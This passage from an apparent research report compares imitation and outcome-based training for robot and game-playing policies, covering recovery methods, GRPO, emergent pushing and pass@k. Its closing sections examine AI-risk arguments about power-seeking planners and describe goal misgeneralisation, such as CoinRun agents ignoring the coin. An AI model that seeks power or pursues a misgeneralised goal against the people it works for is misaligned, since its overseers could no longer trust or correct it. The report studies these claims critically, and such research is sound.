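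Some situations are hard for anyone to demonstrate. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), a Waymo study of automated driving, trained policies on over 100,000 miles of human driving in cities. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly. In the most dangerous situations, adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards reduced failures by more than 38%.

Good drivers rarely get into near-collisions, so even a large dataset of their driving contains few examples of how to escape one, and collecting more on real roads would be dangerous. A policy can practise these situations in simulation if the simulated traffic behaves realistically enough. Demonstrations work better for mistakes like missing a coat hanger, which an operator can reproduce and correct in seconds.

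### Recovering without a human corrector

Some recent methods help a robot recover without corrective demonstrations. The simplest is to move the arm back and let the unchanged policy try again. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) did this with three VLA models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

A small added network reads the VLA model's internal activity and predicts whether the episode will fail. When the probability of failure passes a threshold, between 90% and 99% depending on the model, the arm retraces its recent movements and the VLA model then takes control again. The method records how the arm moved rather than what the model commanded, because a blocked arm would otherwise reverse a movement it had never made.

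On the longest tasks, backtracking raised success from 61.0% to 68.4% for the weakest model, from 85.3% to 92.4% for the next and from 94.7% to 96.3% for the best. Failures fell by between 19% and 48%. All the models had twice the usual time limit both with and without backtracking, so extra time doesn't explain the gain. This suggests that some failures that look like a missing skill happen because the arm is in a bad position, which the policy can't continue from but can leave by retracing its steps.

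Backtracking doesn't put a dropped or displaced object back. It can also interrupt an episode that would have succeeded. Let $F$ be the usual share of failures and $S$ the usual share of successes. If the method rescues a fraction $c$ of the failures and spoils a fraction $b$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

$$cF - bS.$$

On one set of short tasks, the best model succeeded 124 times for every failure. If backtracking turned even 1% of those successes into failures, the model would fail more often than before, even if backtracking also fixed every original failure. This is one reason to expect backtracking to help most on tasks where the policy still fails fairly often.

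The policy stays fixed, so this isn't outcome training as this report defines it, but it still depends on outcomes. Landeg and Tambe trained the failure predictor on about 8,000 to 20,000 rollouts per model, each labelled as a success or a failure. Collecting that many rollouts is easy in simulation but would take a long time on a physical robot.

A more ambitious approach generates the corrections automatically. In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on videos of people handling objects and adapted them with robot data. One predicts how a scene will change after a given movement, and the other estimates how close a scene is to success.

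When a rollout fails, the method takes a state from it and looks for a similar state in a successful rollout. It uses the successful example to guide the policy towards several alternative movements, predicts the result of each, and picks the one with the best predicted result. Copying the successful movement exactly would often fail because the objects are in slightly different places.

Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on a real robot at 30 failed states. The robot executed one corrective sequence, and then the original policy continued without retraining. The robot recovered 19 times with the highest-rated sequence, 10 times with the middle-rated one and once with the lowest-rated. They didn't count how often the original policy recovered without help, but say it typically repeated the failure.

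The policy was first trained to imitate 25 demonstrations per task. It then made 20 new attempts in each of two rounds, while people only reset the scene and judged the outcome. After the policy was retrained on the corrections, its average success over five tasks rose from 41.3% to 85.3%.

The most useful comparison holds the robot's practice data fixed. RECAP without human corrections, trained on the same rollouts, reached 62.7%, and adding the generated corrections raised this to 85.3%. π0.5, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence, showed the same pattern, scoring 62.7% after SFT, 68.0% after RECAP without human corrections, and 88.0% with the generated corrections added. Chen and colleagues explain that the policy mostly learns what to avoid from a failed rollout, but also learns what to do instead from a correction.

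This is some of the best evidence for the data view's claim that corrections carry more information than a success or a failure. But the robot made only 40 attempts per task, compared with RECAP's 600 or 1,200 in the T-shirt experiments, which puts learning from outcomes alone at a disadvantage. The generated corrections also depend on an outcome signal, because the network that rates the alternatives learns from successes and failures.

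Bad corrections are worse than none. When Chen and colleagues chose at random among the alternative movements, success fell to 52.0%, about 11 percentage points lower than training without corrections. The method can repair a failure only if the robot has succeeded from somewhere nearby, so it also has trouble with large mistakes. It produced usable corrections for every failure that stayed close to a successful course, but for only 10 of 15 larger failures that were still recoverable. In 3 of 8 cases where the task had become impossible, it still produced corrections.

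### Familiar movements in changed scenes

A policy can correct small errors well while doing the wrong task. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked a π0.5 model fine-tuned on demonstrations with a bowl to put a plate on a cabinet. It sometimes picked up the bowl instead and placed it perfectly.

Of 381 rollouts with changed instructions or scenes, 69% followed behaviour from the demonstrations, usually that of the original task. Another 27% followed the new requirement at least approximately, and 4% moved incoherently. The researchers also excluded two kinds of change under which a demonstrated behaviour could still be correct. Of the remaining 291 rollouts, 87% followed behaviour from the demonstrations, whether the original task's, another task's or a mixture.

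The model used visual feedback to guide the arm rather than replaying fixed movements, even when it had chosen the wrong target. When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects, the arm often went to the target's old location and picked up whatever was there. In all nine rollouts that combined the two changes, the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position.

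Recovery tests can't always show whether a policy understands its task. A policy that follows a sliding cup may seem to understand, even if it would follow any object in roughly that place. The cloning loss allows this because each instruction in the demonstrations is paired with much the same movement each time. A policy can therefore fit the data equally well by using the instruction to look up a movement or by finding the named object, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't distinguish between the two.

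Different demonstrations can improve a policy's success when objects move. Researchers added examples in which the same instruction required a different movement because the objects were elsewhere, and trained on the matching examples together. In simulation, success after objects swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot, success at unseen positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. Each policy had 400 demonstrations, so the gain came from choosing and using them better.

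The added examples must also look different from the original ones. In one early attempt, mirroring the scene from front to back changed the correct movement but left the main objects in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks then fell from 94% to 24%, apparently because the model could no longer determine the correct movement from the image.

Outcome training has no automatic advantage here. If the objects are always in the same places during practice, a memorised movement earns full reward and reinforcement learning strengthens it. Varying the scene so that this movement fails means the reward favours policies that use what they observe. Liu and colleagues varied positions during practice, which may be part of why PPO worked with new ones.

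In another of their tests, the table held two unfamiliar objects and the instruction named one. PPO succeeded 58% of the time and SFT 30%. Grasp accuracy was much closer, at 75% for PPO and 66% for SFT. So most of PPO's advantage came after the grasp, and the test is only modest evidence that rewards taught the PPO policy to choose the named object.

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, argue that a reward for success gives too little guidance about which changes in a scene matter. They added two terms to PPO, one that encourages the policy to act the same way when only the background or irrelevant objects change, and one that encourages it to act differently when the target object has moved. The simulator provides an altered copy of each kind for every observation.

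In tests with new objects, textures, positions, camera views and lighting, this method raised average success over outcome training with plain PPO by 16.6 percentage points for π0.5 and 9.1 points for OpenVLA. The second term indicates only that the old action is probably wrong, so the policy still needs the reward to find one that works. Peng and colleagues changed the scenes but didn't swap or reword the tasks, so their result doesn't establish that the method would stop a robot from picking up the bowl when asked for the plate.

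### Equal hours for practice and correction

The comparisons so far don't cleanly test outcome training against recovery demonstrations. Liu and colleagues compared outcome training with demonstrations that lacked recoveries, while Hu and colleagues compared recovery demonstrations with other demonstrations. Luo and colleagues came closer with HIL-SERL, which beat HG-DAgger when both had similar amounts of robot data and human intervention. But HIL-SERL also learned from the interventions, and HG-DAgger's operators didn't follow RaC's rule of backing the robot up first. The scores also came from ordinary trials, so they don't show whether a policy recovered from more mistakes or made fewer of them.

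A better experiment would train four copies of one cloned policy on the same physical task, each for the same number of robot hours. One copy would get more ordinary demonstrations, as a control. Another would get RaC's recoveries and corrections, without the robot's own successful rollouts. A third would learn from outcomes alone, and a fourth from both corrections and outcomes. The cloned policy would have to succeed occasionally at the start, or the copy learning from outcomes alone might never receive a reward.

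Researchers comparing corrections with outcome rewards should report human hours as well as robot hours. An operator who provides corrections has to watch the robot constantly, while someone who only resets the scene and records the result might look after several robots. Two methods given equal robot time could therefore require very different amounts of labour, and their ranking could reverse when measured per hour of human work.

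All four policies would then face the same disturbances. The researchers could move the object just before and just after a grasp, push the arm off course, and start some trials from a fixed set of failed states, as in *Learning from Failure*. They should also swap objects to check that a policy that follows a moving target is following the right one. Reliably detecting a difference between 80% and 90% success would take about 200 trials per policy, or nearly seven hours at two minutes per trial.

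The most informative disturbances would be those that the operators never demonstrated and that rarely arose during practice. If the corrected policy handled them as well as the practised one, the data view would be right that people can supply what a clone lacks. If the practised policy did clearly better, that would be good evidence that it had learned something more general by acting on its own and seeing the results than the other policy had learned from corrections.

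## Does outcome training create new behaviour or select from what was cloned?

A movement that surprises a robot's trainers after reward training isn't necessarily new. Two tests that help to identify new behaviour are whether the trained policy does things that appear in none of its demonstrations, and whether it solves tasks that the clone never solves.

Policies trained on outcomes have done things that no demonstration showed. In the clearest case, a policy pushed an object that every demonstration lifted. This is weaker evidence of new behaviour than it sounds, because clones also do things their demonstrators never did, often by accident. Results on unsolved tasks mostly suggest that outcome training selects from cloned behaviour, since a clone with no measured success at a task usually stays at zero after outcome training. There are striking exceptions, but in each of them the clone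 may have had a small chance of success at the start.

### From one demonstration to 97%

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, trained simulated robots with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no value function. The policy makes a group of rollouts, here eight, from the same starting situation. Each rollout $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and all its actions receive the same advantage:

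$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

If all eight rollouts in a group succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. At a 50% success rate, 99% of groups contain both outcomes. At 1% or 99%, only 8% do, which is why *PolicyTrim* (2026) warns that this kind of training stalls once a robot is good. Li and colleagues discard groups with only one outcome and keep sampling until they have enough mixed ones. At a 1% success rate, they would need about 100 rollouts for each mixed group.

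They also made the policy explore more by sampling actions more randomly during practice, loosening the clipping so that unlikely actions could gain probability faster, and dropping the KL penalty. Discarding uniform groups, sampling more randomly and loosening the clipping each raised success on LIBERO's long tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points.

After cloning one demonstration per task, the policy succeeded on 48.9% of LIBERO trials. Practice raised this to 96.9%. A clone trained on 50 demonstrations per task reached only 91.0%, or 99.1% after practice. The difference was largest on the long tasks, where the one-demonstration clone went from 17.3% to 91.7%. With a simulator available, then, practice was worth more than 49 extra demonstrations of each task. (These were ordinary demonstrations, so the result doesn't count against corrective ones.)

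AlphaGo's policy may have won 80% of games against its clone only because outcome training made its choices less random. That doesn't explain the gain Li and colleagues found, because they tested their policies by always taking the most probable action. But their clone already completed almost half of the trials before outcome training, so the gain doesn't show that the policy learned a new way to do anything.

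### Pushing instead of lifting

The best candidate for new behaviour comes from RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. One task is to move a can next to a pot, and in every demonstration the robot grasps the can, carries it over and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy instead pushed the can along the table. It also learned to push in a task that involves placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", for a shortcut by pushing, and regard it as a strategy discovered through reinforcement learning.

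The clone may well have pushed the can at times, even though the demonstrations contained no pushing. It succeeded at moving the can in only 28% of trials, and a gripper that misses a can often knocks it sideways. Some of those knocks would have left the can in the right place. The underlying model had also trained on a large amount of other robot data, which may include pushing. Li and colleagues don't report how often the clone pushed.

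Even a rare accidental push would have been enough for outcome training to select pushing, without the policy having to invent anything. Each training batch contains 512 rollouts, eight from each of 64 starting situations, so a push that succeeds once in 500 rollouts would appear about once per batch. Selection can then spread it quickly. Suppose that 1% of rollouts are pushes, that pushes succeed twice as often as grasps, and that each round of training copies the previous round's successes. The odds of a push then double every round, and pushing becomes the majority strategy after seven rounds.

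Li and colleagues describe pushing as more efficient, but a reward of 0 or 1 is the same for fast and slow successes, as *PolicyTrim* points out. Training may have favoured pushing because it is more reliable than grasping. Speed could still have helped indirectly, because rollouts have a time limit and a slow attempt may run out of time. The training formula also divides each rollout's contribution by its number of steps, so an action in a 100-step success gets twice the weight of one in a 200-step success.

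*VLA-RL* (2025) reports that rollouts get shorter as training succeeds, and attributes this to the model learning more efficient movements. That may be right, but failed rollouts usually last until the time limit, so the average length falls whenever the success rate rises.

The same doubt applies to other apparent inventions, such as the wiggling of the Ethernet plug and AlphaGo's move 37. For pushcut, researchers could at least measure how likely the behaviour was before practice by running the clone many times, with the same randomness as in training, and counting the successes in which the can never leaves the table. If 1 in 100 rollouts ended this way, selection would fully explain the behaviour. If none in 100,000 did, the policy must have developed the push gradually through smaller changes, and it would be fair to call it new.

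### Starting from zero

Li and colleagues also varied how good the clone was before outcome training by using 0, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations of each of five RoboTwin tasks. The table gives success rates before and after outcome training.

| Demonstrations per task | Average of five tasks | Moving the can | Picking up two bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| 100 | 7.3%, then 25.4% | 9.4%, then 51.6% | 1.2%, then 4.3% |
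| 1,000 | 28.2%, then 50.4% | 28.1%, then 61.2% | 29.7%, then 68.3% |

The top row shows the zero-reward problem again. Li and colleagues also infer that practice achieves little below some threshold of competence, and give the rise from 1.2% to 4.3% as an example.

The numbers fit slow growth at least as well as a threshold. Going from 1.2% to 4.3% is about a 3.6-fold increase, as large as the average relative gain with 100 demonstrations. A policy that starts lower needs more rollouts to reach the same level, and the training budget may have run out first. The starting rate also predicts the gain poorly. With 100 demonstrations, the clone was slightly better at placing a phone on a stand (10.1%) than at moving the can (9.4%), but practice raised success on the phone task to only 18.8%.

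*Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) covers many more tasks that start at 0% success. It tested VLA models on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changed objects, swapped positions or altered tasks. One of the models, GR00T, scored 0% on 49 of 120 tasks before PPO. After PPO, 40 of the 49 were still at 0%, but six had reached 80% or more, which seems to contradict the rule that zero reward produces zero learning.

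A policy that scores 0% in testing may still have a small chance of success, however. The published percentages imply about 50 trials per task at the start, and a policy with a 1% success rate would fail all 50 trials 61% of the time. Training allows many more attempts, since Jiang and colleagues used 15 million simulator steps for each group of ten tasks. If a rollout lasts at most about 500 steps, as in Li and colleagues' LIBERO runs, that is an average of at least 3,000 rollouts per task. A clone with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 would probably fail all 50 initial trials and then succeed about three times during training.

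Learning could also have spread from one task to another. Jiang and colleagues trained one policy on a group of tasks, so rewards from a task it could already do changed the same network it used for the others. If a policy gets better at grasping bottles in general, it may become able to complete a bottle task that it had never completed before.

A policy that never succeeds in one setting can also have some competence in another. Li and colleagues put a policy cloned from 1,000 simulated demonstrations on a real robot, where it picked up a bottle in none of 50 trials. After practice in simulation only, it succeeded in 14% of trials. The clone had presumably picked up bottles occasionally in the simulator, so it could be rewarded for doing so during practice.

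### Changing the instruction instead of the movement

Random variation in a robot's movements mostly produces slightly different versions of the same attempt. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a π0.5 policy told to close a microwave. It picked up a nearby mug, carried it to the microwave and stalled, apparently because the scene resembled a training task in which it had to put a mug inside. Moving the arm a few millimetres to either side wouldn't make it close the door. AlphaStar's researchers made a similar argument about random exploration in StarCraft.

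When researchers changed the instruction to "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the same policy sometimes closed the door without further training. The model could already make the movement, but the ordinary instruction had never produced it in their tests.

Their method uses this to explore. The robot's policy stays fixed at first while a separate vision-language model watches its failed rollouts and proposes new wordings. In each of ten rounds, the model suggests five wordings per task, and the robot tries each one ten times. Any wording that leads to at least one success goes into a pool. Outcome training then draws instructions from the pool, and uses the original instruction more often as the policy gets better at following it. The reward always depends on the original task, so a strange instruction can still earn reward if it produces the right result. Jiang and colleagues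 test the finished policy with the original instruction only.

For GR00T, ten of the 49 zero-start tasks reached 80% success or more with varied instructions, compared with six under ordinary PPO. One task went from 0% to 92% with PPO but stayed at 0% with varied instructions, while five others showed the reverse. For π0, varied instructions barely helped, with average success on its 49 zero-start tasks at 12.7%, compared with 12.2% for PPO. One would expect this unevenness if learning depends on a few lucky early successes that one run gets and another doesn't.

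The choice of instruction wording matters more than its variety. On one group of tasks, the π0.5 policy before outcome training averaged 6.8% success with random rewordings and 29.2% with wordings chosen after watching its failures. On a real robot arm, 128 practice attempts per task raised average success across three tasks from 15% to 45% with varied instructions and to 20% without them, measured over 20 trials per task.

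These results support one version of the selection view, in which a model can contain useful behaviour that random sampling under the usual instruction almost never reveals. A measured success rate of 0% may therefore be due to the instruction as much as the model. Jiang and colleagues say their method can only draw out movements the model can already make. One of their π0.5 tasks is less clear, though. It had no recorded success at the start of outcome training, even with the new wordings, and none after 30 updates, but its success rate was 82% after 120. They say they can't tell whether other tasks helped or the policy eventually succeeded by chance.

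### Reading pass@k

If selection is the right explanation, it would be useful to measure what a clone can do before outcome training. The July 2026 study *Look Before You Leap* tries to do this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k rose from 33% with one attempt to 92% with 32. The study takes this as evidence that VLA models can already produce competent behaviour but are weak at identifying which of their actions are good.

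The curve is much less informative than that. The study made $N$ rollouts of each task, counted the $c$ successes, and estimated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

For a single task, this depends on the model only through $c$. The single-try success rate therefore determines the whole curve, and the rise with $k$ adds no further evidence.

Stacking cubes shows how this works. The clone succeeded on 2% of single tries. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 32 succeeds is

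$$1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 48\%,$$

and the study reports 50%. A policy that knocked cubes together at random and made a stack 2% of the time would have the same curve. The 50% may even rest on a single success. When $c = 1$, the formula reduces to $k/N$, which is 64% for the 50 rollouts that the study says it made. One success in 64 rollouts would match the published numbers exactly, since 1/64 rounds to 2% and 32/64 is 50%.

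The extra information in the average over tasks is about how success rates differ between tasks. If every task had a 33% success rate, at least one of 32 attempts would almost always succeed. The average is only 92% because a few tasks have success rates close to zero.

Pass@k would be more useful if all k attempts began from the same starting position. A clone that succeeds half the time might always succeed from half of the starting positions and never from the others, or it might have an even chance from all of them. With 32 attempts from each position, it would solve 50% of positions in the first case and nearly 100% in the second. Comparing the same positions before and after outcome training would then show whether the trained agent could solve any that the clone could not. Yue and colleagues made this kind of comparison with mathematics problems and found that base language models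 overtook the trained ones at large k.

A model that can produce a good action may still fail to choose it. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, but a robot has to choose before it acts. *Look Before You Leap* also tested this harder kind of selection, training a small network on simulated outcomes to choose among actions proposed by an unchanged VLA model. Average success with π0.5 rose from 62.7% to 67.8% over 12 simulated tasks. On five tasks with a real robot, success rose from 42.8% to 55.6%. These gains must come from selection, since the model proposing the actions never changed. They are useful but modest, though a more accurate way of judging actions might achieve more.

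### Improvement without an outcome signal

Researchers can also measure what a clone already contains by improving it without feedback on which attempts succeeded. *Trust Your Instincts* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with a VLA model by basing the reward on the model's own confidence. In 2,000 rollouts, the model succeeded more often when it gave its actions higher probabilities. The method therefore treats the most confident rollout in each batch as an expert and rewards the other rollouts for following a similar path. It also keeps a small pool of confident rollouts from earlier batches.

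This reward measures resemblance rather than success, so training on it isn't outcome training. The reward may still carry a little outcome information, because the length of a rollout depends on when the simulator ends it. For a clone trained on the full set of LIBERO demonstrations, it raised average success from 91.0% to 97.2%. Li and colleagues had reached 99.1% from the same starting point using true outcomes. The clone's own confidence was therefore enough to produce about three-quarters of that gain.

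The picture changes when the clone is weak. Both groups also started from clones of a single demonstration per task:

| LIBERO tasks | Clone | After self-reward | After true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.6% | 84.0% | 98.2% |
| Object | 54.9% | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| Goal | 59.6% | 83.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 17.3% | 11.0% | 91.7% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall on the long tasks to a "prior threshold", a minimum level of skill that the model needs before it can learn from its own rollouts. They argue that a weak policy strays so far from a successful course that similarity to its own best guess becomes meaningless. If most rollouts fail, the one with the highest confidence is often a failure too, and the model learns to imitate it.

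But the last column shows that 17.3% was enough when the reward was accurate. How good a clone has to be before practice helps therefore depends partly on the reward. Occasional successes are enough if a true outcome signal identifies them correctly, but with a self-reward the clone's confident attempts have to be right fairly often. On the long tasks, the outcomes supplied information that the model's confidence did not, even if the successful movements came from the clone.

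Chess provides an even simpler case, with no reward or practice. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. One network's training data included only games by players rated up to 1,000, and another's only games by players rated up to 1,300. When the networks almost always played their most probable move, both reached a rating of about 1,500. The first network was therefore rated about 500 points above the strongest players in its data, and the usual rating formula predicts that it would score about 95% of the available points against them.

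This result contradicts a strict imitation ceiling. Zhang and colleagues explain it as a majority vote in which the players' scattered mistakes cancel out. They also proved that, in a simplified setting where every player faces the same positions, a network can beat the best player only if it favours the most probable moves (sampling at a low temperature). If it copies the players' move frequencies exactly, it performs like their average. In real games, most of the improvement came from a few positions where a better move made a large difference.

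A third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player is roughly a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. Voting removes mistakes that players make separately, but it can't supply an idea that none of them had. Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence of novel solutions.

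An agent can therefore outperform all its demonstrators without any new behaviour. Superhuman scores alone can't settle whether outcome training creates or selects.

### Lost variety and forgotten tasks

If outcome training works by selecting, it should discard the behaviours it doesn't select. *VLA-RL* gives a rough measure of this. The entropy of the policy's actions gradually fell during training, meaning the policy concentrated its probability on fewer actions. This isn't necessarily harmful, because entropy falls when a policy stops making small random errors as well as when it abandons a whole strategy.

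In the pushcut example, if pushing has completely replaced lifting, the robot will fail whenever there is an obstacle between the can and the pot. If lifting survives as an alternative, a little more practice could bring it back. Measuring this would mean counting the distinct ways a policy succeeds, as well as how often it succeeds.

Some of the narrowness comes from cloning. Li and colleagues say that VLA models tend to settle on a few solutions because their demonstrations are so alike, so they added randomness during practice. They also removed the KL penalty, partly because it could discourage new behaviour. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that SimpleVLA-RL did badly at shirt folding and was sometimes unstable, and attributes this to the missing penalty. However, this was a rival's test on a type of model that SimpleVLA-RL doesn't officially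 support, so other explanations are possible.

A policy can also forget whole tasks. Li and colleagues found much less forgetting with outcome training than with further cloning. They took a policy that had cloned one demonstration of each of ten LIBERO tasks, trained it further on nine of them and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this with nine different held-out tasks. Further cloning, with 450 demonstrations of the other tasks, reduced success on most of the held-out tasks to 0%. Outcome training raised success on all nine held-out tasks, including from 43.3% to 71.8% on one spatial task.

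Li and colleagues call the held-out tasks unseen, but the starting policy had already copied one demonstration of each. The experiment therefore measures how well the policy kept and built on a skill it had barely learned. The results probably differ because further cloning pulls the policy towards the new demonstrations wherever they differ from its current behaviour. Outcome training works with the policy's own actions, so it can raise success with smaller changes. Adding the tenth demonstration back into the cloning data might have prevented much of the forgetting.

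Outcome training can still make a policy worse, even at a task it is practising. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with π0, success on one task fell from 78% to 8% under PPO and on another from 75% to 0%, while the average over all tasks rose. With varied instructions, both tasks ended at 96%, but a different task fell from 53% to 0%. The final tests used only about 25 trials per task, but these drops are too large to be chance variation in the tests. Since one network had to learn a group of tasks, learning some may have overwritten the skills needed for others.

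## Does outcome training make an agent act for consequences?

An agent trained by imitation repeats a step because people took it in similar situations. Outcome training, whether it creates behaviour or selects it, keeps any step because it led to the result. Some writing on AI risk argues that outcome training therefore produces agents that choose actions for their effects, whether or not people would approve of the steps.

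Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers agents that engage in "agentic planning", which means making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. The worry is that a capable planner would have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, suggest that such objectives might come from training. All else equal, they expect a policy to learn the goals that most consistently accompany reward.

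The argument merges three claims. The first, about selection, is that training kept the agent's actions because of their effects. The second, about foresight, is that the network predicts the effects of its actions when it chooses them. The third, about goals, is that the agent keeps pursuing the same result in situations unlike its training. The first claim can be true of an agent even if the other two are false.

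### Selection needs no foresight

Outcome training selects actions for their effects by definition. But the REINFORCE update works on any policy, including one that predicts nothing. In the one-decision game from earlier, the whole policy is a single number that rises after wins. Training selected that number for its effects, but the number contains no model of the game.

Cloned actions are often the result of selection too. People choose most of their moves for a reason, and DeepMind gave AlphaStar's clone further training on games that experts had won. The difference is whose purposes guided the selection. Suppose a robot's operator moves slowly near a glass to avoid breaking it. Cloning copies the slow movement, but outcome training removes it if the reward depends on speed and not on broken glasses.

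### Foresight in a network trained by reinforcement learning

Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner but leaves open whether AlphaStar is one. AlphaGo looks ahead explicitly using a search algorithm that programmers wrote. The version trained only on human games also searched ahead, so AlphaGo's planning didn't depend on outcome training. It is harder to say whether a network without search can learn to look ahead.

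The best evidence that outcome training can make an agent act for consequences comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a search program or an explicit model of the game. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict from the network's internal activity whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board as input, so the network itself carried information about its future moves.

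The probes' predictions form paths between boxes and targets when drawn on the board. The paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some change course when the obvious route is blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, the predicted paths became more accurate.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's activity. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern for "never goes here" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern pointing towards the long route at the start of the long route. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in about 30% of cases. When the patterns concerned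 a box's route instead of the agent's own, the success rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

Changing these internal plans changed the network's moves over many steps, so the network was using them. The evidence that it also evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a poor path gives way to a better one. The network's design may also have helped it learn to plan, since it does three rounds of computation before each move and its internal layout matches the board square by square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

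### Foresight learned by imitation

A network can also acquire look-ahead by copying. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone, which proposes a move in a single pass through its layers. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't.

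For each puzzle, the researchers ran the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one. They then copied the activity at one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much less likely the correct move became. If the network looks ahead, its choice should depend heavily on the activity at the square where the player's following move will land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity there in one middle layer reduced the odds of the correct move enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding that one, the altered square and the square where the immediate move lands, would on average take it down only to about 37%. A probe also correctly identified the following move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

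The puzzles were unusually tactical, so the result doesn't mean that the network looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override the network's look-ahead. Finding look-ahead inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its move.

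The network that Jenner and colleagues examined learned to look ahead by imitating a planner, which is the most important detail for the argument about outcome training. It trained by supervised learning on search results from an earlier model. Wins and losses presumably shaped that earlier model, as they did AlphaGo Zero.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, show how strong such imitation can be. They took the positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a network to predict these 15.3 billion estimates, then had it play whichever move it rated highest, without any search.

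The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It also found the whole sequence of moves in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, solved 95.6% with search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) later described a network that matched the strength of earlier grandmaster-level networks with a thirtieth of the computation.

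Copying Stockfish's evaluations worked much better than copying its moves. In a test with smaller networks and equal numbers of training examples, the networks that predicted evaluations were rated at least 250 Elo points above the one that predicted Stockfish's best move. A 250-point gap corresponds to the stronger player scoring about 81% of the points. The best move alone doesn't show whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses immediately.

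So the training method is a poor guide to whether a network looks ahead, because a policy cloned from a planner can do so and a policy trained on outcomes may only have useful reflexes. A more direct test of what outcome training adds would be to apply the Sokoban probes and interventions to a cloned policy, train that policy on outcomes, and then repeat the probes and interventions.

Ruoss and colleagues also found that an agent can predict well and still not stick to a plan. When their network was winning easily, several moves could all have a predicted winning chance near 100%. Because the network had no record of its past moves, it would sometimes start towards one checkmate, switch to another, and end up drawing or even losing. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%, so the network's playing rating reflects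 some help from Stockfish.

### Goals that change when the setting does

An agent that performs well throughout training may still not have learned the goal its reward was meant to teach. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

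In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was sensible. When the ratio was reversed, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless. In a maze, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

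These agents did pursue something consistently in new settings, which gives the claim about goals some support. But the habit "keep moving right and avoid obstacles" describes the CoinRun agent about as well as the goal "reach the end of the level" does. In further tests, Langosco and colleagues found more support for moving right than for heading to the wall at the end. They also found that the part of the agent that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it's hard to say that such an agent has a single goal.

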